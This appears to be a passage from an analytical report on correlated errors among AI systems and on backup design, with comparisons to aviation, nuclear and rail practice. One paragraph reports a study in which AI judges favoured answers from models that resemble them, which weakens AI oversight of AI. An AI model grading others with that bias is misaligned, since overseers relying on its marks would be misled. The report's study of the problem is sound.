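| Mean failures per million inputs, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million inputs, three versions voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Chance that a second version fails when the first has failed | 1.8% | about 15% |

The agents wrote better programs than the students but made worse teams. Their average program failed about half as often, yet their average trio failed more than three times as often. (The last two rows do not appear in either paper, but follow from the published counts.)

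This is weak evidence that AI systems in general share more errors than people do. A single misconception produced almost the whole effect, and with another specification the agents might have shared no misconception, or a worse one. Many of the 48 programs also came from the same model writing in different languages, whereas each student wrote only one program. The two sets of a million inputs also differed, and Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) used data from Ron and colleagues to show that the faults a program displays depend on the mix of inputs. The students' higher error rate may reflect inexperience, since Shape of Code notes that people in later studies made far fewer errors. The specification has been public for decades, so some of the models may have been trained on solutions to it.

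The student experiment shows that people who work apart still make the same mistakes, so a hospital should not assume that two radiologists fail independently just because they are people. But neither experiment paired a human-written program with one written by an AI agent, which would be the most useful comparison for someone choosing between a human backup and a second AI system.

### Many problems instead of one

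In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested far more cases. They took 224 problems from programming contests and had twelve models write solutions to each one in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, which produced 900 programs per problem. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then ran the rest through about 30 further tests per problem and counted a program as reliable only if it passed them all.

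Voting helped a little. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for three programs voting and 0.91 for five. To judge whether that is a lot or a little, Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain with what independent failures would have given:

share of the gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

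The third quantity, reliability under independence, has to be calculated. Suppose three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. None is fully correct, so their average reliability is zero. Each passes a given test with probability 0.9, so if their failures are independent, at least two of the three pass it with probability 0.972. The probability that the vote is right on all 20 tests is then 0.972²⁰, or 0.57, and since the average reliability is zero, this is also the gain that independence predicts. If all three programs fail the same two tests, the vote fails them too and gains nothing. If no two of them fail the same test, the vote passes all 20 and gains 1, which is more than independence predicts. The study adds up the actual gains over many groups of programs and divides the total by the sum of the predicted gains.

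If the five programs had failed independently, reliability would have risen to about 0.95. It actually rose by 0.03, which was 44% of the gain expected under independence. The percentage was nearly the same with three programs.

When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 0.24. Mixing programming languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Using different models therefore helps more than the easier options of varying the language or prompt, but it still achieves less than half of the potential gain.

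The choice of models also mattered. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and groups of five programs drawn from these two achieved a share of 0.69. This is the best evidence in either AI study that a buyer could find a good backup by measuring which systems fail on different cases. However, a high share does not guarantee a reliable result. The most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the best single model, scored 0.98 by itself. A buyer who could identify the best model would therefore have lost reliability by adding weaker ones to the vote.

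Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had made the same error, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. These programs could have failed together on other inputs.

### How far the AI results reach

Both AI studies are preprints, and neither tests software in use. Ron and colleagues studied a single specification. Nogueira and colleagues covered many more problems but excluded those that most programs solved or most failed, so their reliability figures describe moderately difficult contest problems rather than programming in general. Their share of the gain is a more useful result than the level of 0.88, which is hard to interpret because only 68% of all the programs that passed the basic tests were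 fully correct. Averaging problem by problem may explain some of the difference between these two figures, but Nogueira and colleagues do not discuss this.

That share has a weakness too, because the calculation treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard and so counts ordinary variation in difficulty as evidence against independence. Nogueira and colleagues partly dealt with this by separating routine tests from extreme ones, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Failures overlapped more than chance predicts in both groups, and more strongly on the extreme inputs. This matters to a buyer because the backup fails along with the main system, whatever the cause of the overlap.

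Contest problems might make the models look better or worse than they are. The problems date from 2021, so some solutions may have been in the training data. Nogueira and colleagues argue that a memorised solution would usually be correct and so would not add to the joint failures. They also argue that contest problems are a best case for diversity, because real projects have vaguer requirements that several systems could misread in the same way. This is plausible but untested. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), a comment on another multi-version AI paper, Martyn Thomas hoped for more research before anyone claimed that the technique was good enough for safety applications, since language models may share oversights just as people with similar training do.

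The biggest limit may be the choice of models tested. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of their cost. Among the models they did test, the stronger ones had failures that were less similar to those of other models. If that trend continues, combining better models could capture more of the gain. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on the extreme inputs, so a buyer would need several strong models rather than several copies of the strongest.

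## How do aviation, nuclear power and rail combine diverse machines with human backup?

For decades, designers of aircraft, spacecraft, reactors and railways have had to choose backups for computers. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed them that separately written programs can fail together. They still use diverse machines, but in nearly every case they also keep trained people who can take over.

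### Airliners that fly by computer

In most earlier airliners, cables linked the pilot's controls to the hydraulics that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers read the pilot's sidestick and work out how far each surface should move. If all these computers failed together, the crew could lose control of the aircraft.

Certification rules allow a catastrophic failure of this kind at most once in a billion flight hours, on average. Officials set this limit by starting from a target of no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours from all such failures together. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them.

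Testing alone cannot show that software meets this target, because the test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability people require of critical software can exceed what anyone can demonstrate. A manufacturer that cannot prove a program free of faults can at least avoid putting the same fault in every computer. Aviation standards do not prescribe how to do this, and Airbus and Boeing chose different methods.

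The A320 has two types of computer for pitch and roll, built by different companies with different processors. Each computer has one channel that calculates commands and another that monitors them, and the two channels run different software, making four programs in all. As Bishop explains, a computer shuts down if its two channels disagree by more than a set margin, and another computer with a different mix of software takes over. Small disagreements don't matter, because the computers keep measuring how the aircraft is moving and correcting their commands.

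The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight computers, each with three channels. The three channels have processors from different manufacturers, and the engineers used a different compiler (the tool that turns a program into machine instructions) for each. But all nine channels run the same program. Boeing originally planned for separate teams to write three versions, but dropped the plan because it expected the teams to ask so many questions about the requirements that they would no longer be independent. This worry was reasonable, since Bishop reports that each team in the NASA-led experiment with 20 programs asked 150 questions on average. Under the method he describes, any resulting change to the specification goes to every team.

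Boeing protected the 777 against a faulty processor or compiler but accepted that a mistake in the program would reach every channel. Airbus's approach also gives some protection against programming mistakes, but neither approach can protect against a wrong requirement.

Both manufacturers also gave the pilots a way to fly without these computers. In the A320, a wheel beside the pilots moves the horizontal tail surface and the pedals move the rudder, both through mechanical links. This is enough to keep the aircraft under control while the crew restores the computers. In the 777, the pilots can switch off the three main computers and send commands through simpler electronics, and cables still connect their controls to a few of the surfaces. Without these other paths, the pilots' skill would be of little use as a backup when the computers failed.

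### Can machines replace the second pilot?

Large airliners in Europe must have two pilots. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and perhaps later letting one pilot fly the whole journey. EASA commissioned research from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, and the final report came out on 18 June 2025, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

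EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for the cruise proposal. This is narrower than a finding that flying with one pilot is dangerous. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) notes several times that manufacturers had not provided details of the systems they plan to build, so the study could not assess those systems. EASA left the burden of proof with those who want to remove the pilot.

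Much of the second pilot's value comes from checking the first pilot's work. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot came back. Rutten and colleagues think an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but that current technology cannot check every task and decision.

A second pilot also notices when the first is ill or asleep. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues use this as the standard a machine would have to meet. They found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation. A colleague, however, can notice sweating, closing eyes or an odd decision, and can ask a question. The danger is real, since 80% of the crews in one simulator experiment reported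 high fatigue during the solo period.

The sleeping pilot would still be on board, but a person who has just woken up can be impaired for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. A hospital that keeps radiologists on call without regular work would have a milder version of this problem, since they would be available but might not be ready to take over in time.

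Some of the experiments had few participants, and one found no effect of waking on crew performance. The second pilot also backs up a person more than a computer, so the study doesn't directly test whether a second machine can replace a human backup. Still, it is a rare case of a regulator examining whether machines can replace a trained human backup.

EASA has left open the question of whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology first, and according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025), it had already moved its target from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime, EASA wants airlines to use the new cockpit technology with two pilots on board and collect data on whether it improves safety. A hospital could likewise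 run model B for years before letting its radiologists' skills lapse.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same flight software, written by IBM, and compared their results. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a mistake in IBM's program, so the fifth computer ran backup software that another company, Rockwell, had written separately.

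NASA left the choice between the Space Shuttle's two flight programs to the crew, because in a majority vote the four copies of one program would always have outvoted the other. The commander or the pilot could switch to the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller, but no crew did so in flight in 135 missions.

The backup did delay a launch, however. To be ready to take over at any moment, it had to follow the data that passed between the main computers and the Shuttle's sensors. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to lift off, the backup could not synchronise with the main computers, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. John Garman, a NASA software manager, later explained that an earlier change to the main software had created a 1 in 67 chance of a small timing error each time the computers started. The main computers could work with this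 error, but it caused the backup to reject some of their data. Engineers restarted the main computers, and the problem disappeared.

NASA had added the second program to guard against faults, but the link between the two programs introduced a new one. The error caused only a delay because it appeared on the ground. A hospital that connects models A and B would also need software to pass scans between them, compare their answers and switch from one to the other, and faults in that software could interrupt both models.

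### Nuclear reactors

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when they pass a limit. New designs typically have four redundant channels. If all four run the same software, one mistake in it can disable them all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not ask companies to estimate how likely a common-cause failure is, because it considers traditional design analysis unable to predict one. Under its guidance for reviewing digital systems, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a company normally has to assume that the failure happens and work out what the plant would do. The company can leave a failure out of the analysis by showing that the system's design prevents it. There are two main ways to show this.

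One approach is to build diversity into the system, using different parts that can each do the job without the others. These parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could stop the system from doing its job. The NRC extends this rule to engineering and maintenance tools that could affect more than one part. This is stricter than checking only whether separate teams wrote the programs.

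The other is testing, but only if the system is simple enough to test with every possible combination and sequence of inputs. No AI system that reads images could be tested this way, because even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels can form more than 10³⁰ different images.

If neither way works, the company can rely on a backup outside the system, either another automatic system or action by the plant's operators. The backup may do a different job from the system that failed, provided it keeps the plant safe. If the backup is automatic, the company must show that the same fault is unlikely to disable it and that it is good enough to work under the conditions of the accident.

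To rely on an operator's action as backup, the company must show that people can do it reliably and in time, using displays and controls that the fault does not affect. The NRC's *Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Issues* (2007) allowed operators to serve as the backup only if the plant could wait at least 30 minutes for them to act. Otherwise, the company had to install a diverse automatic backup. The NRC reasoned that operators would be under great pressure in an emergency nobody had foreseen, and that people fail much more often than digital equipment. The 2024 guidance instead requires the company to show that its operators can act within the time the event allows, with no fixed minimum.

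The NRC therefore prefers machines where speed matters, but it doesn't let them replace the operators. It expects every control room to have displays and manual controls that the fault is unlikely to affect. Operators must be able to use these to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the core, maintain the supply of coolant, and seal and protect the containment building. The controls should connect to the pumps and valves downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that an operator's commands bypass the faulty software. The mechanical links in an A320 follow the same principle.

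As an exception to the rule, a company may propose a different approach if its plant is equally safe without these controls. Since 2023, the NRC has also let companies argue that a common-cause failure adds too little risk to need an automatic backup. The main test is whether the failure would increase the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year. A company can assume the failure is certain when it calculates this increase, and if the plant still passes, there is no need to estimate how strongly the channels' failures are correlated.

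The NRC is also concerned about failures that look like successes. It warns that if emergency cooling starts only partly but the displays show a full start, operators may take longer to respond than if cooling had not started at all.

In their guidance, Britain's nuclear inspectors treat one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs protection. The limit applies to the whole system, not to each channel, so a company can't claim a lower rate by multiplying the failure rates of several channels. The inspectors allow for a lower rate if software engineering improves. Sizewell B has a second protection system alongside its computer-based one, and the second system uses no software.

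Engineers can also use different physical means of protection. US rules require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different principles, and one must use control rods. Bishop describes a Canadian design, CANDU, in which two different computers operate separate shutdown mechanisms. Either can stop the reactor, so the computers don't need to agree. He prefers this kind of diversity where it is available, because programs written to the same wrong requirement will all do the wrong thing. In a German experiment with reactor software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

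According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), the NRC found that foreign regulators all consider diversity necessary but accept different ways of showing that a plant has enough protection.

### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros are the clearest case of machines replacing a trained person on board. Lille opened one in 1983, and Copenhagen and Paris now run trains with no driver. The control system lets each train move only as far as the track is known to be clear. If a train loses contact with the system, or the system cannot locate it, the brakes come on.

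A stopped train is usually safe for long enough for someone to arrive, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air without falling. Metro operators can also halt every train at once, whereas air traffic controllers cannot halt the aircraft in flight when their computers break down.

Much of the driver's work has also disappeared rather than passed to a machine. Drivers used to watch for people and obstacles on the line, but many driverless metros keep people off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors. The computer's task is therefore much narrower than the driver's was.

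Railway interlocking, the system that stops two trains from being given conflicting routes, is unusually easy to specify because it works with simple facts such as whether a signal is on or off. Bishop considers it a good use for separately written programs because its requirements are well established and there are few other kinds of diversity to choose from. But correct programs can still disagree. If two trains approach the same junction, one program may stop the first train while another stops the second. Both answers are safe, but the programs have to agree on one, and the comparison points needed for this can make the programs less different.

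Driverless metros still keep some human backup. Controllers watch the network, and staff can go to a stranded train and drive it by hand or lead the passengers out. These people need fewer hours of practice than full-time drivers, and there can be far fewer of them, because they have time to respond once a train has stopped. Stopping can still harm passengers, who may be stuck in a hot tunnel or need medical help.

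### Why the precedents only partly fit AI

How much human skill these industries keep depends largely on what happens when the machines stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it always has pilots on board. A reactor can shut down in seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so operators must still be able to cool it. A metro train can stop and wait. Diverse machines reduce the need for people in all three industries, but only the metro could do without a trained person on the spot, more because of its brakes than because of diverse software.

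AI systems often do tasks that have no safe stop, or where it is hard to know when to stop. A train brakes automatically when it loses contact, which is easy to detect, but no alert sounds when an AI system misses a tumour.

Comparing two AI systems is also harder than comparing two flight computers. Two channels in an A320 should produce nearly the same number, so engineers can set a margin beyond which one of them must be wrong. Two AI systems proposing treatment plans may give very different answers that are both acceptable, or similar answers that are both dangerous. Classifying a scan as normal or abnormal is closer to the railway's simple facts, so cross-checking is more practical there than in open-ended work.

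Bishop concluded that diverse software inspires the most confidence when each program is already unlikely to contain design faults. He thought diversity should add to careful quality control, not replace it. Aircraft and reactor manufacturers can work from a detailed specification and then leave the software largely unchanged for years. By contrast, nobody has written a complete specification of what a tumour looks like, and AI providers may replace their models every few months.

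These precedents may be too cautious for many uses of AI. Regulators designed them to prevent accidents that could kill hundreds of people or contaminate a region, and a company that uses AI to sort invoices doesn't need a failure rate of one in a billion. The NRC also prefers automatic backups in the first 30 minutes, which shows that a human backup is sometimes the worse choice.

But where these industries rely on people, they train them to stay competent. Reactor operators regularly practise emergencies in simulators, including unusual ones. Even so, the NRC doubted in 2007 that the operators' procedures would cover every way digital systems might fail together.

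## How similar are the errors of today's AI models?

Flight computers and reactor protection systems fail so rarely that engineers can hardly measure how often two of them fail together. AI models make enough mistakes that researchers can compare their errors directly, by giving many models the same questions and checking which ones each model gets wrong. Nearly all of this research is on language models, which read and write text, not models that read scans.

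### Three measures of similarity

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. If a question has four options and unrelated models pick among the three wrong ones at random, they agree a third of the time. The measure shows whether anyone comparing the models' answers would notice a shared failure, since the comparison reveals an error only when the answers differ. It doesn't show how often both models err. On yes-or-no questions it is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer, so it would be useless for models that classify scans as normal or abnormal.

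Chance-adjusted agreement uses all the questions. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and, with four options, will share a wrong answer on another 0.3%. Agreement of 81.3% is therefore no sign of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this expected agreement:

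similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 for unrelated models, 1 for models that always agree, and negative for models that disagree more often than they would by chance. If the two models in the example gave the same answer on 90% of questions, their similarity would be 0.46. Where models report a probability for each option, the measure uses those probabilities instead of only the final choice.

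The third measure is the error correlation r. For answers that are either right or wrong, r is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated. If both models have the same error rate p, the second fails on a share p + r(1 − p) of the first one's failures, which is the number a hospital needs.

Correlation is harder to interpret when the answers are numbers. The error of a forecast is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts have correlated errors. If two models always forecast 50%, their errors have a correlation of 1. If they output random probabilities between 0 and 100%, the correlation is 0.75 when half the events happen.

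### What the leaderboards show

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of over 350 models, using data from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on standard exams. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

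More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. But on Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 points higher for a shared company, 8 for a shared underlying design and only 5 for greater accuracy. A buyer who picks two highly accurate models from rival companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

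Models with unrelated names can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Using one as a backup for the other would have given almost no protection against errors.

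Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose from the weakest group to the strongest. All the models predate February 2025, and the questions were again multiple choice.

A model is also worse at checking another model's work when the two make similar errors. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to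 judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

### Tempting options and hard questions

The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make some more tempting than others. Suppose one of the three wrong options attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally. Two unrelated models would then agree 59% of the time when both err, almost exactly as often as the models on Helm. So the 60% figure alone does not show that the models share a flaw.

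Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, took this objection further in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that gives each option of each question its own difficulty. Under this baseline, two models can choose the same tempting wrong option and still count as unrelated. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

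This baseline also has a weakness, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the baseline treats the models' agreement on them as normal. For example, when Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated to each other, but the similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

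The Helm results did not show whether the models are truly unrelated or so alike that their similarity went undetected. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Those models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to accuracy or subject, so some of the similarity remained under the richer baseline.

Goel and colleagues had dismissed difficulty as a minor factor, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They and Jo and colleagues could both be right, because the first study asked whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy, and the second asked whether it explains the overall level of similarity.

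The dispute over baselines matters less to someone choosing a backup than to someone studying monoculture. In the hospital example, A's and B's errors were unrelated once the difficulty of each scan was taken into account, yet B still failed on 42% of the scans that A misread. The choice of baseline doesn't change how many scans both models miss, but it does matter for deciding what to do about them. Changing providers won't help if the scans are hard for any AI model, but a differently built model might help if the errors come from tendencies the current models share.

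### Law, forecasts and estimates

Questions about a country's law are closer to work that people might hand over to AI. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because the paper gives neither the exact calculation nor a figure for unrelated models. If 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models guessing at random would average 67%.

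A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, well below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. That is true for a buyer who knows which model is best, but voting did better than picking a model at random, which would be right about 75% of the time on average. If 15 models with that average had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting therefore gained about 10 percentage points over the average model, compared with about 23 if errors had been independent.

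At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. I think the figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The five questions that every model missed are also weak evidence, since one depended on a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine.

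In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made no real difference. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But random probabilities can produce a correlation of about 0.75 on this measure. The right baseline for real models depends on their skill and caution, and Spiro does not calculate it. He compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from earlier research, not from Metaculus users answering the same questions.

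Spiro also found, more convincingly, that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they all make in the same direction. However, these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not share the bias.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized open models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.83. Every model guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, so part of this correlation, as with forecasts, came from subtracting the same true value from each model's guess. After this common tendency was removed, the correlations were still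 0.60 to 0.69.

Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no common bias would have reduced it by at least 74%. Mixed teams of five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than teams made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixed teams significantly beat the most accurate model.

When copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but their error hardly changed. Someone who relied on disagreement as a warning would have had far fewer warnings, even though the answers were almost as wrong as before. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the most capable models available, and they limited how long the models could reason.

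### Frontier models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a dataset in which the better answer is labeled. The models were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, a second model would also err on about 60% of the pairs that the first got wrong.

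Ten judges built from smaller open models were right on only 63% of the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.18. Among the frontier models, using different companies did not visibly lower the correlation. It averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether hard questions explained the overlap by adjusting for the small models' performance on each pair. The correlation among the frontier models stayed at 0.47. This suggests that hard questions don't fully explain the overlap, but the test isn't decisive because small models' results can't show which questions are hard only for strong models.

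Errors in the answer key are a more serious worry, and they matter more as models improve. When a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to err in the same way. Suppose two models err independently on 3% of pairs, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each model will appear to err on about 8% of pairs, as these frontier models did, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.59. Wrong labels could therefore in principle explain the entire result.

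The existing checks don't settle this. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they tested only the small models, which make so many real mistakes that a few more caused by wrong labels would make little difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, but their models were weak too. The 60% figure is therefore best treated as provisional until someone checks by hand the pairs that all the frontier models got wrong.

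*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted how often all the models in a large group fail together. Pairwise correlations do not determine this rate. Suppose each of three models fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their errors were independent. All three might fail together in a quarter of cases, with exactly one failing in the rest. Or exactly two might fail in three quarters of cases and none in the rest, so that all three never fail together.

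Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on about 2%. The count is small, and automatic grading may have inflated it, since the best model scored only 84% on problems that leading models had nearly mastered by early 2025.

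Chen's most useful experiment changed the format of the questions but kept the content the same. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions, according to a panel of five AI judges. When dozens of models guess among a few options, one of them usually gets the right answer by luck. Most of the evidence on similar errors comes from multiple-choice exams, so it may overstate how easy it is to find a model that succeeds where the others fail. A backup that has to write a treatment plan would have no options to guess from.

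### What a second model adds

Similar errors hardly matter during an outage. If system A is unavailable and system B is still running, B can do the work about as well as A did, with many of the same mistakes.

Similarity between models matters most when one of them is wrong. If the RewardBench results are accurate, a second frontier model is right on about 40% of the first one's errors. A coin toss would be right on half of them, since there are only two answers to choose from. The errors of a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models, which implies that it would be right on more than half of their errors. But it would also be wrong on about a third of the pairs that the frontier model got right, so its low correlation would be of little use without a reliable way to choose between the two models' answers.

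Majority voting is one such way, and its record is mixed.

| Test | Models voting | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 models | 75% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 3 frontier | 92% | 93% | 93.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 6 frontier, 5 small | 78% | at least 93% | 91.5% |
| Human preferences on safety | 3 frontier | 71% | – | 68.0% |
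| Human preferences on safety | 6 frontier, 5 small | 67% | – | 71.3% |

The last two rows show some benefit from mixing strong and weak models. By the formula for independent opinions, the six frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent judges on both tests, and adding the five small judges raised this to between three and four. This improved the vote on the safety test, but only to the level of an average member of the frontier trio.

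The quality of the models matters at least as much as their diversity. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that a simple vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard exam and 2 points below on an easier set. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that no combination of models corrected grammar significantly better than a single GPT-4o model with extra training for the task.

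The clearest gain came from models of similar quality. On the hard exam, Chen found that three different but comparably accurate models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage held in all 60 ways he divided the data. On the mathematics problems, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

Choosing the right model for each question would gain more, but nobody in these studies managed it. Chen tried four automatic methods on the easier set, where a perfect chooser would have gained 4 points over the best model. The best method captured 9% of that gain, which is too little to distinguish from none.

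A second model is probably more useful for flagging cases for human review than for voting on the answer. Suppose two frontier models each err on 80 cases in 1,000 and share 48 of those errors, as the RewardBench figures imply. They disagree on 64 cases, and the first model is wrong on 32 of them. A person who rechecked those 64 cases without making a mistake would reduce the first model's errors from 80 to 48. But that person would have to be right on every case where two of the best AI models disagree, and would never see the 48 errors the models share.

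## Why do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies may fail on the same cases because they learned from the same text, because they have similar designs, because one was derived from the other, or because the cases are hard for everybody. Buying a second model from another company removes only some of these causes.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement on errors when the other characteristics stay fixed. A shared company, a shared design and high accuracy each added to agreement. These and similar characteristics explained 34% of the variation between pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 61% on Helm. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a shared company made no clear difference. The reported characteristics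 do not include how much training text two models share. On Helm they also leave out design, because companies often keep it secret.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of model family in their study of numerical estimates. Errors had an average correlation of 0.833 between models of the same family and 0.825 between models of different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation was slightly higher between models of the same generation (0.871) than between models of different generations (0.824). Seven of the 15 models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the comparison provides little evidence about other families. Errors were also so similar across families that belonging to the same family could add little to the correlation.

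### Text from the public web

Language models learn largely from text on the public internet. Spiro points out that this gives models from different companies the same narratives and the same sense of how often things happen. Every model may learn mistakes that are common on the web and lack knowledge of subjects missing from it.

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs had security flaws. The models made broadly the same errors, which he attributes to insecure public code in the training data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) draws a similar inference from 12,000 answers about writing systems, in which models from four competing companies erred in the same directions. Those errors are unlikely to come from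 something peculiar to one company. But the four companies may also use similar methods, and neither study varied the training text to test its effect.

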